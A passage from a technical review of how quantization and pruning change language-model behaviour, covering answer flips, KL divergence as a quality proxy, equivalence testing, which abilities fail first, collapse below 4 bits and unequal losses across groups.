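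If compression changes 80 answers on a test with 1,000 questions, the flip rate is 8% regardless of $f$, the fraction of those changes that are improvements. When $f$ is 0.5, there are 40 improvements and 40 regressions, and the score stays the same. When $f$ is 0.4, there are 32 improvements and 48 regressions, and the score falls by 80 × 0.2 / 1,000, or 1.6 percentage points.

Kübler and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B and found that $f$ was 0.50 with FP8 weights and activations, 0.46 with FP8 cache and attention, and 0.43 with 4-bit weights. Even with 4-bit weights, there were about three improvements for every four regressions, so most of the changes cancelled out.

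### The silent zone

KL divergence tracks the number of changes well, but an operator choosing a build also wants to know whether KL predicts quality. Nikolić and colleagues tested this on 28 public builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model. They measured each build's KL from its 16-bit reference model on Wikipedia text, then averaged the build's scores on tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and tool use.

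Across all the builds, those with higher KL tended to score lower (the rank correlation was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral). Among the builds closest to the reference model, KL did not reliably predict which would score higher. Nikolić and colleagues call this range the silent zone.

| Within the silent zone | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| Number of builds | 17 | 16 |
| Highest KL included | 0.064 | 0.027 |
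| Correlation of KL with average score | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Correlation of KL with number of changed answers | +0.94 | +0.55 |
| Correlation of KL with share of improvements ($f$) | −0.14 | −0.41 |

KL still tracked how many answers changed, but it did not reliably indicate whether the changes were improvements. Other fidelity metrics, including perplexity and the share of matching top tokens, did no better. KL on individual prompts didn't help either. When exactly one of two Qwen builds solved a programming problem, it was the build with the lower KL on that prompt only 42% to 49% of the time.

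The near-zero correlation is limited evidence that KL divergence and score are unrelated. Nikolić and colleagues set the KL limits so that the correlation inside them wouldn't be statistically significant, so the result is partly due to how they chose the limits. They got similar correlations when they instead selected builds that kept at least 99% of the reference model's score, but narrowing the range of scores also weakens any correlation. With so few builds, the 95% intervals for the correlation run from −0.53 to +0.54 for Qwen and from −0.63 to +0.33 for Devstral, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

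Benchmark noise could easily hide a small drop in quality. Two publishers' Q6_K builds of Devstral have the same size and the same KL divergence of 0.0027, yet one scored 0.711 and the other 0.697. Every build in the zone except the 0.711 one scored between 0.690 and 0.700, a range narrower than the gap between these two.

All four researchers also have a commercial interest in the result, because they are affiliated with ByteShape, which publishes its own builds. Its 4-bit Qwen builds had higher KL than competitors' builds of similar size, but one had the highest average score on the list. ByteShape's *ShapeLearn-Lite Held Up. ShapeLearn Did Better* (2026) also promotes a set of the company's builds as performing better than their KL ranking suggested.

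Across seven models, Helcig and colleagues found that accuracy falls roughly in proportion to KL even close to the reference model, which seems to contradict the silent zone. They use this relationship to choose bit widths.

Both findings can be right if the loss in accuracy, like KL, grows with the square of the error in the weights, while the number of flips grows only in proportion to the error. Suppose a build changes 80 answers in 1,000 and loses 1.6 points. Chance would move the score by about $\sqrt{80}/1{,}000$, or 0.9 points. Halving the error would leave 40 changes and an expected loss of 0.4 points, which is less than the chance variation of 0.6 points. KL would still predict the average loss, but a test of 1,000 questions could no longer measure it reliably. If so, the silent zone partly reflects the size of the benchmarks. KL remains useful for discarding badly damaged builds,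 but choosing among the rest requires a large test on the actual task.

### Showing that two models are equally good

McNemar's test can detect a loss, but a non-significant result doesn't show that there is none. Suppose a compressed build corrects 4 of the original model's answers and spoils 4 others on a 100-question test. The two scores are identical, but the 90% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −4.7 to +4.7 points.

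An equivalence test presumes that a difference matters until there is evidence that it doesn't. The tester first chooses a margin $m$, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and then looks for evidence that the true difference is smaller. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, which must reject both the hypothesis that the build is worse by $m$ or more and the hypothesis that it is better by $m$ or more. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-m$ and $+m$. With 80 changes in 1,000, split evenly between better and worse, the interval is ±1.5 points, so the build passes with a margin of 2 points and fails with a margin of 1.

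Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many questions such a test needs if the two models are in fact equally accurate:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{m}\right)^2 p,$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that change between right and wrong. The difficulty of the benchmark doesn't enter the formula directly. With a margin of 2 points, GPQA needs 749 questions and MMLU needs 2,164, because compression typically changes 4.8% of GPQA answers and 14.0% of MMLU answers in the public results that Singh collected. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions.

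Singh intends these sample sizes to give an 80% chance of passing, but they give only about 60%, because the result has to fall within both the upper and lower limits. An 80% chance requires a z-value of 1.282 instead of 0.842, which raises the sample sizes to about 1,040 for GPQA and 3,000 for MMLU.

A build can be measurably worse than its reference model and still pass a test that allows a 2-point loss. Kübler and colleagues found that a 4-bit build of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 lost 0.87 points over 25,282 questions. Chance can't plausibly explain the loss, but its 90% interval runs from 0.5 to 1.2 points, well inside the 2-point margin. By the same calculation, their FP8 build of Llama-3.1-8B is equivalent to its reference model within 0.4 points.

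Many public comparisons are too small to show either a loss or equivalence. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons from public files that record how a reference model and its compressed build did on each question of a benchmark. In the newer part, which covers 309 comparisons of Llama-3.1 builds from one vendor, 17% showed equivalence within 2 points and 78% showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, accuracy was exactly the same before and after compression, but some answers had still flipped in 128 of those.

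Singh also audited 16 published claims that a build is as good as its original. None stated a margin in advance, and none came with question-by-question results for the tasks it covered, so outsiders can't run the test. Sample size was less of a problem, since 10 of the 11 claims with enough detail to assess used enough questions for a 2-point margin by Singh's formula.

### How well 4-bit models hold up

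Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2025) ran more than 500,000 evaluations of the Llama-3.1 family for *“Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death”?*, the largest of the recent comparisons. They call FP8 lossless, report losses of 1% to 3% for 8-bit integer weights and activations, and find 4-bit weights competitive with 8-bit integers. The last finding compares two kinds of compression, so it doesn't show that 4-bit weights are as good as 16-bit ones.

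The study spread its 500,000 evaluations over many models, formats and benchmarks, so the total doesn't determine how small a loss it could detect. Kübler and colleagues object that the study compares average scores without estimating their uncertainty. Their paired test, with about 25,000 questions, had an 80% chance of detecting a loss of roughly half a point. It found significant losses in 4-bit builds from the same group, including the 0.87 points for Mistral Small. Helcig and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2025 study, write that 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ can lose 3% to 5% on some complex tasks.

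Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, tested whether complete written answers get worse. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 7 means complete and correct and 4 means a clear error or visible incompleteness. For each of 220 prompts, Kaplan took two random samples from the uncompressed Qwen2.5-7B and compared each build's rating with the average rating of those two samples.

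The two samples from the uncompressed model also served as a null comparison. Their average ratings differed by 0.05 points, but the difference on a single prompt had a standard deviation of 0.94. Repeated ratings of the same text varied much less, by about 0.26 points per rating, so a more consistent judge would hardly narrow the intervals. A second null comparison used a form of speculative decoding that in theory leaves the output distribution unchanged. During development, it exposed two faults that would otherwise have looked like losses in quality.

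Kaplan chose a margin of 0.3 points before the main run. The table shows the change in rating, with its 95% interval, for two builds. One uses the 4-bit NF4 format, and the other was made with HQQ, a 3-bit method that uses no calibration text.

| Prompts for Qwen2.5-7B | Number | 4-bit NF4 | 3-bit HQQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | 40 | +0.09 (−0.12 to +0.30) | −0.46 (−0.78 to −0.15) |
| Short Python functions | 60 | −0.06 (−0.31 to +0.19) | −0.84 (−1.17 to −0.52) |
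| Arithmetic word problems | 40 | −0.04 (−0.14 to +0.07) | −0.09 (−0.29 to +0.12) |
| Chinese prose | 40 | −0.16 (−0.42 to +0.10) | −0.91 (−1.24 to −0.58) |
| Hard mathematics and programming | 40 | +0.24 (−0.12 to +0.59) | −1.11 (−1.54 to −0.69) |
| All prompts | 220 | +0.01 (−0.10 to +0.12) | −0.70 (−0.85 to −0.55) |

The 4-bit build passed the equivalence test over all prompts, and so did a 4-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B. The 3-bit build failed, and the same 3-bit method lowered Llama's score by 1.84 points. Kaplan's abstract extends the 4-bit result to Chinese, but 40 prompts are too few to establish equivalence there. Even the 90% interval for Chinese reaches about −0.38, so a loss larger than the margin is still possible.

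A margin of 0.3 points also leaves room for large drops in some answers. If one answer in ten dropped from a 7 to a 4, the average would fall by 0.3. The interval for the 4-bit Qwen build over all prompts is tighter. It rules out anything much worse than one such drop in thirty answers, unless improvements in other answers offset the drops.

On the hard problems, Kaplan also checked answers by computation. Two samples from the uncompressed model had different outcomes on 9 of 40 problems, while the 4-bit build differed from the uncompressed model on 5. In mathematics, the uncompressed model solved 19 of 27 problems in one sample and 15 in the other, the 4-bit build solved 18, and the 3-bit build solved 12.

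Kaplan's results partly support the objection to fidelity metrics. For the 3-bit Qwen build, similarity to the reference model's token probabilities was a poor predictor of which answers lost quality (rank correlation 0.19). The effect of changing a token depends on the kind of token, and prose allows more harmless changes than mathematics does. In an earlier experiment, replacing a digit with a plausible alternative changed the judged outcome 23.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% for punctuation, though the model had been almost equally confident in both.

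Migdał tested builds of Qwen3.8 27B on harder tasks. The 17 GB Q4_K_M build matched the 55 GB BF16 model on GPQA Diamond (198 science questions), IFBench (instruction following), and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 agentic programming tasks). A 2-bit build did somewhat worse on GPQA Diamond and clearly worse on Terminal-Bench, and a 1-bit build scored about as well as random guessing on GPQA Diamond.

Tests of this size can detect a collapse but not a small loss. If compression changed the outcome of 10% of the 89 programming tasks, the margin would have to be about 10 points for the test to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence. For GPQA Diamond, at GPQA's typical flip rate, the margin would be about 4.6 points. Nobody can repeat most of the tests with more questions on the same files, because the publisher has since replaced those files.

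So 4-bit builds are often good enough for open-ended chat, where a loss of a point or so may not matter. But the losses measured in Llama and Mistral show that compressing a model to 4 bits does not always preserve its quality.

### When the compressed model scores higher

When a build outscores its reference model, the gain may be partly luck rather than a benefit of drift. One Devstral build scored 0.711, while its reference model scored roughly 0.697, judging by which builds Nikolić and colleagues count as within 0.5% of it. But a nearly identical build also scored 0.697, and the highest of 41 noisy scores is likely to be somewhat inflated by chance. Testing on a new set of questions would show whether the advantage is real.

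The random choice of calibration text can also determine whether a GPTQ or an AWQ build scores better. Singh made five builds with each method for each of four models. Each pair of GPTQ and AWQ builds used the same calibration passages, drawn at random from one collection of web text. In 5 of 8 model-benchmark combinations, the better method depended on which passages were drawn.

Other gains are repeatable but come from the scoring. Nikolić and colleagues told Qwen3.6 to answer MMLU questions with only a letter, but it often began to explain its reasoning, and the scoring software then failed to find an answer. Builds with higher KL tended to score higher on this test, with a rank correlation of +0.39. A plausible reason is that compression made the model less likely to explain its reasoning, which would raise its score without adding knowledge. Scoring effects can be large. Singh reports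 that a different rule for extracting answers from the same output raised one uncompressed model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

If a gain survives these checks, the build is better on average. With 80 changes in 1,000 answers and an $f$ of 0.6, it gains 1.6 points from 48 improvements and 32 regressions. For chat, that is a good reason to prefer it. A regression test would still flag all 80 changes, and if the answers were loan decisions, 32 applicants would get a wrong decision where the reference model was right. The higher score also doesn't make the developer's safety evaluation any more applicable to the build.

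## Which abilities, facts and groups are lost first

A compressed model can score almost as well as its reference model on average and still have lost much of one ability. Studies disagree about which abilities go first. von Rad and colleagues compared seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets and found that models mostly keep their factual knowledge, while reasoning, multilingual ability and instruction following decline. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found that compressed models lose a larger share of their knowledge of popular subjects than of obscure ones. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, cite a 2024 study by Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues in which pruning damaged the recall of facts before abilities that use information in the prompt. Wang and Bagci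 trace much of the disagreement to how the studies ask for answers and score them.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Most knowledge tests are multiple choice, and a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% of four-option questions right. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, guessing gets it almost nothing. A ruined model therefore seems to keep some of its knowledge. A chance-corrected score removes this advantage:

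$$c = \frac{a - \kappa}{a_0 - \kappa},$$

where $a$ is the build's accuracy, $a_0$ is the reference model's and $\kappa$ is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 1 means no loss, and 0 means that the build does no better than chance.

Von Rad and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B look different after the correction. All four pruned builds lack half their weights, and "2:4" means pruning removed exactly two of every four consecutive weights.

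| Build | MMLU accuracy | Share kept | Share kept, corrected | GSM8K accuracy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 61.4% | | | 76.8% | |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 61.4% | 100% | 100% | 71.6% | 93% |
| SparseGPT | 48.3% | 79% | 64% | 36.9% | 48% |
| Wanda | 40.6% | 66% | 43% | 19.5% | 25% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 28.3% | 46% | 9% | 9.3% | 12% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 27.6% | 45% | 7% | 4.4% | 6% |

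Correcting for guessing removes much of the apparent gap between knowledge and reasoning. The 2:4 Wanda build keeps 45% of its raw accuracy on MMLU and 6% on GSM8K, but after the correction it keeps 7% on MMLU and 6% on GSM8K. For the two builds with scattered pruning, the correction cuts the gap by about half, to 16 to 18 points. Guessing also affects GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question. The scattered Wanda build fell from 33.3% to 23.3% there, which is 70% of its original accuracy but no better than guessing.

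Some of the remaining gap may come from the answer format, since GSM8K requires a written solution and MMLU only requires choosing an option. Wang and Bagci audited 20 earlier studies and could recompute 13 rankings of which tasks are most fragile. In nine of the 13, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed once Wang and Bagci corrected for chance or compared tasks in the same format. The differences remained in two rankings that already compared tasks in one format. In one of those two, quantized models lost harder mathematics before easier mathematics.

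### The same order under seven kinds of damage

To separate the effects of method, task and format, Wang and Bagci varied each independently in eight instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They damaged the models randomly by adding noise to the weights, zeroing weights, silencing neurons or removing layers, and also compressed them with Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. They applied each kind of damage at several strengths, for a total of more than 1,100 conditions.

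The 16 tasks had 300 questions each. Some tasks were simple exercises, such as adding two-digit numbers, naming capital cities or copying a nonsense word, and ten came from standard tests. Wang and Bagci posed every question in four formats. The model chose among listed candidates, wrote only the answer, wrote it inside a JSON template (a standard format for structured data) or wrote it twice, separated by a comma. Wang and Bagci pre-registered their main predictions, pass marks and analysis code.

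They describe the losses with one equation for the chance-corrected score,

$$c = e^{-nh}.$$

Here $h$ is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and $n$ is the fragility of one task in one format, which doesn't change with $h$. At $h = 0.2$, a task with $n = 0.5$ keeps $e^{-0.1}$, or 90%, of its ability, and a task with $n = 4$ keeps $e^{-0.8}$, or 45%. Doubling $h$ to 0.4 lowers these to 82% and 20%. Both tasks lose more as the damage gets stronger, but the task with the higher $n$ always fails first. Fitted separately to each model and kind of damage, the equation explained 70% to 95% of the variation.

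Two kinds of damage break tasks in the same order if the tasks' fragilities correlate. Wang and Bagci compared them after removing the effect of format:

| What they compared | Median correlation of task fragility |
|---|---|
| Two kinds of random damage, same model | 0.904 |
| Compression and random damage, same model | 0.875 |
| Same random damage, two models | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Wanda, two models | 0.924 |
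| SparseGPT, two models | 0.927 |
| GPTQ, two models | 0.095 |

The three compression methods removed abilities in nearly the same order as random damage did, although their reliance on calibration text could easily have produced a different order. The agreement doesn't depend only on a few extreme tasks, since it was still 0.727 without the three sturdiest tasks and the most fragile one.

GPTQ failed the pre-registered test across models. Within one model it roughly followed the random order, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.90, but the order in one GPTQ model barely predicted the order in another. Wang and Bagci ran only three or four GPTQ settings per model, against eight for each pruning method, so noisier estimates may partly explain this. The failure matters because GPTQ was the only practical quantization method in the study, and operators quantize far more often than they prune.

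### Margin, familiarity and format

Three properties of a question predict when the model will fail it: how much text the model has to produce, how large a margin the reference model has on that kind of task, and how common the answer is. Wang and Bagci compared the sturdiest and most fragile quarters of questions on each property. The difference in the share of ability kept, averaged over all damage, was 0.42 for the amount of text, 0.33 for the margin on the task and 0.17 for how common the answer is.

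Tasks with smaller average margins failed earlier in every model, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.73. Margins predicted fragility better than the reference model's accuracy did in six of seven models, so task difficulty alone doesn't explain which tasks fail first. In the noise model of flips, survival depends only on the ratio of margin to noise. Combined with the exponential equation, this makes $n$ proportional to a negative power of the margin. The power is −2 if $h$ grows with the variance of the noise. Doubling the margin of a task with $n = 4$ would then cut $n$ to 1 and raise the share kept at $h = 0.2$ from 45% to 82%. The median estimate of the power was −1.95, but estimates for single models ranged from −0.74 to −3.07, and Wang and Bagci had not pre-registered this analysis.

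Differences in margin also explain why knowledge can seem either robust or fragile. Capitals of well-known countries had some of the largest margins in every model and were among the last to fail. The knowledge questions in MMLU had middling margins and failed earlier than the average task.

To test the effect of familiarity, Wang and Bagci counted how often each answer occurs in Dolma, an open collection of 2.6 trillion tokens of training text. Among questions that the reference model got right, those with rarer answers failed first. The median rank correlation between frequency and survival was 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for SciQ, a set of science questions, but only 0.08 for codes that the model had to look up in the prompt, which requires no stored knowledge. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it usually named a more common one.

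This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, who tested 11 compression methods on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They grouped questions by how popular their subject was and measured the share of its original accuracy that each group kept after compression. Under pruning in fixed patterns such as 2:4, the share kept was 23 to 40 percentage points above the overall share for obscure subjects and 4 to 14 points below it for popular ones. With most 4-bit methods, every group was within 5.3 points of the overall share. The models were still most accurate on popular subjects. The pattern was less consistent on a second dataset.

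One of Wang and Bagci's two explanations is that Wu and colleagues sorted questions by how common the subject was, rather than the answer. A question asking where an obscure footballer was born has a rare subject but a common answer if he was born in London. For capitals, the frequency of the city predicted whether the fact survived compression, even among countries mentioned equally often (partial correlations of 0.48 to 0.70), but the frequency of the country added almost nothing to the prediction.

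The other explanation is that some correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model gets 12 of 100 obscure questions right, six from knowledge and six because it tends to guess common answers. It also gets 40 of 100 popular questions right, all from knowledge. If compression destroys half the knowledge in both groups but leaves the guessing habit, the model keeps 9 of 12 correct obscure answers, or 75%, and 20 of 40 popular ones, or 50%. Obscure facts then seem to survive compression better, even though the model lost the same proportion of each. Both explanations are plausible, but Wang and Bagci didn't test them on Wu and colleagues' data.

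The more a model has to write, the earlier it fails under compression. Typical fragility was 1.4 times as high for writing a bare answer as for choosing among candidates, 2.1 times as high for writing the answer in JSON and 6.5 times as high for writing it twice. If a compressed model keeps 90% of its ability to choose, the equation implies that it keeps 86% with bare answers, 80% with JSON and 50% when it has to write the answer twice.

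Much of the loss in the stricter formats comes from formatting errors rather than lost knowledge. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the double-answer format broke the template, and 79% of those outputs still contained the right answer. An operator whose software rejects malformed output would count all of them as failures, so it helps to record template errors separately from wrong answers. Wang and Bagci couldn't explain why writing an answer twice is harder than JSON, which has more symbols to get right. The advantage of choosing an answer over writing a bare one depends partly on the correction for guessing. When they set the chance of a correct guess to zero for all written answers, choosing held up better in only five of eight models, fewer than the seven they had predicted.

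### Forecasting what a build will lose

A shared order lets researchers forecast losses without testing every ability of every build. Wang and Bagci measured each task's $n$ under random damage. For each compressed build, they estimated $h$ from four calibration tasks and predicted accuracy on the other twelve. The median error was 11 to 12 percentage points. Assuming that every ability declines by the same proportion gave errors of 20 to 21 points.

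The forecast was almost as good when $n$ came from other model families, with errors of 0.117 to 0.125. An operator could therefore use published values of $n$ instead of damaging a model in four ways to measure them. Forecasts that used only the reference model's own margins and format effects from other models had errors of 0.133 to 0.142.

Wang and Bagci had predicted a forecast error of at most 0.10, but the error was larger for all three compression methods. Two random runs of the same damage at the same strength differed by 0.117, so there may be little room to improve the forecast. An error of 11 points is too large for the forecast to replace testing, so it is more useful for deciding which tasks to test first.

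The forecast order is also less certain for the builds that operators usually deploy. The accuracy test covered only conditions in which the model kept between 10% and 90% of its ability on the typical task, while a good 4-bit build usually keeps more than 90%. Among builds that kept at least 85%, the forecast order had a rank correlation of only 0.55 to 0.65 with the actual order.

The order did not hold for long answers either. Wang and Bagci tested written reasoning, programming, instruction following and function calls in four models, under random noise and Wanda. Only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same place in the order, fewer than the 12 they had required. In three models, written mathematics was more fragile under Wanda than under noise. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (*Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, 2026) also found no fixed order when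 they measured how well compressed models predict the text of reference solutions. Under mild pruning by weight size, question answering degraded least in Qwen3 models and most in Gemma 3 models.

Monitoring a compressed model without labelled questions doesn't reliably show how much accuracy it has lost. Wang and Bagci tried to predict the accuracy drop in a new model from its template errors, the rise in its loss on a fixed text, and its KL divergence on that text. Template errors did best, explaining 38% of the variation. The other two did worse than predicting the average accuracy drop for every model.

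None of these studies tested plain low-rank truncation, so they don't show whether it removes abilities in the same order. The closest results are for two related methods. Wu and colleagues tested SliceGPT, which rotates a layer's inputs and deletes the weakest directions, but it ruined two of their three models at every setting, and they dropped it from the later analysis. von Rad and colleagues tested Low-Rank Clone, which shrank Qwen-2.5-7B to 4 billion parameters. The smaller model kept 92% of the original's knowledge score and 57% of its reasoning score, without correction for chance. But Low-Rank Clone's developers also trained the smaller model on 20 billion tokens of text, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of lowering the rank.

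### Collapse below 4 bits

The order in which abilities fail matters most in a narrow range of precision. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several methods on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. At 4 bits, the models kept most of their performance on every type of task. At 2 bits, knowledge and reasoning were close to collapse. Task types differed most at 3 bits, where common-sense performance held up well even in small models, while knowledge and reasoning held up only in much larger ones.

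Cheng and colleagues measured the drop in 14 open models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters. They used plain rounding with one scale per output channel and recorded the rise in average loss on correct solutions, in nats per token. A rise of 1 nat means that the build typically gives each correct token 37% of the probability that the reference model gave it. At 8 and 6 bits the loss changed by at most 0.01 nats. These are some of the results at lower precision:

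| Model | Mathematics, 4-bit | Code, 4-bit | Mathematics, 3-bit | Code, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | +1.99 | +2.35 | +26.15 | +27.94 |
| Gemma 3 1B | +0.95 | +0.59 | +15.33 | +14.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.33 | +0.23 | +18.46 | +17.15 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | +0.56 | +0.73 | +8.83 | +10.83 |
| Qwen3 14B | +0.09 | +0.31 | +9.30 | +10.79 |
| Muse 30B | +1.58 | +2.06 | +11.14 | +11.18 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +0.16 | +0.21 | +4.70 | +4.63 |
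| OLMo 3 32B | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.68 | +1.22 |

At 4 bits, the smallest models generally degraded most, though Muse 30B degraded nearly as much as the smallest Gemma. At 3 bits, 12 of the 14 models collapsed, with loss rising by 6 to 28 nats across mathematics, code and question answering. Giving 100,000 tokens equal probability would produce a loss of 11.5 nats, so the 3-bit Gemma models were worse than random guessing. The two OLMo 3 models did not collapse, but only the larger one stayed reasonably close to its reference.

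The change is so abrupt because of how rounding works. A symmetric grid has 7 steps on each side of zero at 4 bits, 3 at 3 bits and 1 at 2 bits. Suppose the weights follow a Gaussian distribution and the largest is three standard deviations from zero. The steps are then 0.43, 1 and 3 standard deviations wide, respectively. Weights smaller in magnitude than half a step round to zero, which removes 17% of the weights at 4 bits, 38% at 3 bits and 87% at 2 bits.

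*Why Sub-4-Bit Vision CNNs Collapse and Where Mixed-Precision Recovery Stops* (2026) describes how rounding errors have little chance to cancel in compact image networks, whose filters may have only nine weights. A language model adds up thousands of inputs at a time, which protects it better at 4 bits.

Better quantization methods lower the bit width at which models break down. At 3 bits, Cheng and colleagues found less damage when smaller groups of weights shared a scale, so their results for plain rounding overstate the loss from a careful 3-bit build. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three Polish-focused models with 7 to 11 billion parameters in GGUF files. All three still worked with the 3-bit recipe Q3_K_M but collapsed with the 2-bit recipe Q2_K. One of them, PLLuM, saw its pass rate on 67 tasks fall from 22.4% to 1.5%, with 14 tasks lost and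 none gained.

Quantizing the key-value cache to 6 bits can severely damage a model, even though quantizing the weights to 6 bits hardly affects it. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports that a Qwen model's success at following instructions fell from 69.5% to 16.8% with a 6-bit cache.

### Why a larger model can be more brittle

Larger models usually degrade less at a given bit width, as the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 results at 4 bits show. That is one reason to quantize a large model instead of running a small one at full precision. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for a fixed total number of bits, 4-bit models had the best accuracy on altered inputs, because the saved memory can hold more parameters.

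The damage from pruning depends less on model size. When Cheng and colleagues deleted the smallest 30% of weights, the loss on mathematics rose by 0.68 nats in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and by 4.04 nats in the 27-billion-parameter version. Among models of about 30 billion parameters, the rise ranged from 0.01 nats for OLMo 3 to 4.04 for Gemma 3. Model family mattered more than size, but the researchers didn't identify why.

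Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found a reason why size might sometimes hurt. They studied how a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". A few attention heads find the name earlier in the sentence and raise its logit. If compression weakens these heads, other parts of the network can make up for some of the loss. Gupta and colleagues separated the two effects as

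$$\text{harm} = \text{deficit} - \text{repair}.$$

The deficit is how much less the damaged heads contribute to the lead of "Mary" over "John", and the harm is how much that lead shrinks.

Attention heads in six Pythia models were first switched off until the right name's lead had fallen by 0.5 logits in each, before counting any compensation by the rest of the model. In the 410-million-parameter model, that compensation was about 0.55 logits, so the lead ended up slightly larger than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits were not recovered. Part of the difference comes from heads that normally reduce the right name's lead, by 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one. These heads reduce the lead less when the name's signal weakens, so the small model can recover more this way. Other attention heads also compensated for much more of the loss in the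 small model.

The pattern was similar when Gupta and colleagues rounded the name-finding heads to 4 bits. Harm made up 55% of the deficit in the smallest model and 91% in the largest, though the share didn't rise steadily with model size.

These results are compatible with the usual finding that larger models are more robust, because the experiment matched the models by damage rather than bit width. In the 4-bit test, Gupta and colleagues chose how many heads to round in each model so that the deficits were as close as possible to 0.5 logits. In practice, the same bit width may cause a smaller deficit in a larger model. If rounding caused a deficit of 1.0 logits in the small model and 0.4 in the large one, the large model would still be harmed less (0.36 compared with 0.55).

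Larger models may also have wider margins before compression, as Shewale and colleagues found in reward models. Even the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model had an average lead of 4.3 logits, so losing 0.38 would rarely change its answer. The paper's experiments show that larger models repair less of the same damage on one kind of sentence, which is a narrower finding than the title's claim that compression hurts more as models scale. A compression recipe that works on a small model still needs to be tested on a larger one.

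### Rare classes, languages and groups

Concern about unequal accuracy losses began with image classifiers. Hooker and colleagues showed in 2019 and 2020 that pruned classifiers could keep their overall accuracy while most of the errors that pruning added were concentrated in a few classes and unusual images. In 2022, Tran, Fioretto and colleagues linked such differences to the gradient of a group's loss function and the group's distance from the decision boundary.

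As with single prompts, a group's gradient can be far from zero even when the average gradient is zero. Suppose 95% of the training examples belong to group A and 5% to group B. At a minimum of the average loss, the groups' gradients satisfy $0.95\,g_A + 0.05\,g_B = 0$, so $g_B = -19\,g_A$. To first order, a small change in the weights then changes group B's loss 19 times as much as group A's, in the opposite direction. This can help or hurt group B, which may be one reason why the results on fairness conflict. Wu and colleagues cite studies in which compression consistently increased errors for underrepresented groups and others in which moderate quantization made models fairer.

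Unequal losses can sometimes be avoided when a model is made smaller. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) pruned a small network that sorts internet traffic into normal activity and 33 kinds of attack. Removing 80% of the weights in every layer lowered accuracy by 16 points. But macro-F1, which weights every class equally, fell by half, from 0.542 to 0.271, and the network became much worse at identifying 17 of the 34 classes. It still flagged attacks but often named the wrong kind, and false alerts doubled.

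Biswas traced most of the damage to the first layer, which has only 192 weights, three in each of 64 filters. Pruning left 38 of these weights and cut 46% of the filters off from the input. Leaving the first layer unpruned reduced the loss of macro-F1 from 0.271 to 0.013 and barely changed the model's size. Recomputing the stored averages in a normalization layer, without changing any weights, reduced the loss to 0.039. The detector has about 30,000 parameters, so this fault is unlikely in a language model whose layers have millions of weights each. The case is still a reason to check for a faulty setting before concluding that a class is lost.

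Compression is also more likely to change a model's predictions on inputs unlike its training data. *Towards Understanding Model Quantization for Reliable Deep Neural Network Deployment* (Hu, Guo and colleagues) compared eight image and text classifiers with their quantized versions on 42 altered or unfamiliar test sets. Image changes such as fog or blur raised the rate of disagreement between the original and quantized models by up to 5.28 percentage points. Retraining a model on the inputs where it disagreed with its quantized version removed some of those disagreements but created new ones on other inputs.

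The evidence on languages is mixed. von Rad and colleagues report a decline in multilingual ability, but their score also includes a test of social bias. Global-MMLU-Lite, which uses MMLU questions in 14 languages, is a better comparison because it has the same format as MMLU. After correction for chance, the 4-bit GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B kept all of its ability on MMLU and 78% on the multilingual test. The AWQ build kept 94% on the multilingual test. Qwen-2.5-7B under GPTQ kept 98% on MMLU and 96% on the multilingual test. Scattered Wanda pruning of Llama reduced MMLU ability more, leaving 43% on MMLU and 51% on the multilingual test. An average over 14 languages doesn't reveal whether those with the least training text lose most. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Marchisio and colleagues that found losses in lower-resource languages, and a 2025 study by Mekala and colleagues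 that found losses on long texts.

An average over groups can stay the same while the results for individual groups change. In one 3-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B, Wu and colleagues found that the preference for stereotypical answers rose by about 6 points in sentences about men and fell by about 4 in sentences about women, while the overall score hardly changed.

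## Long outputs, agents and the cost per answer

The longer an output is, the more likely compression is to change it. After the first changed token, the compressed model is continuing a different text from the original model. If every token has the same chance $p$ of changing, independently of the others, an output of $n$ tokens stays identical with probability $(1-p)^n$. At 1% per token, 37% of 100-token outputs would stay identical, but only 0.7% of 500-token outputs would.

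### After the first changed token

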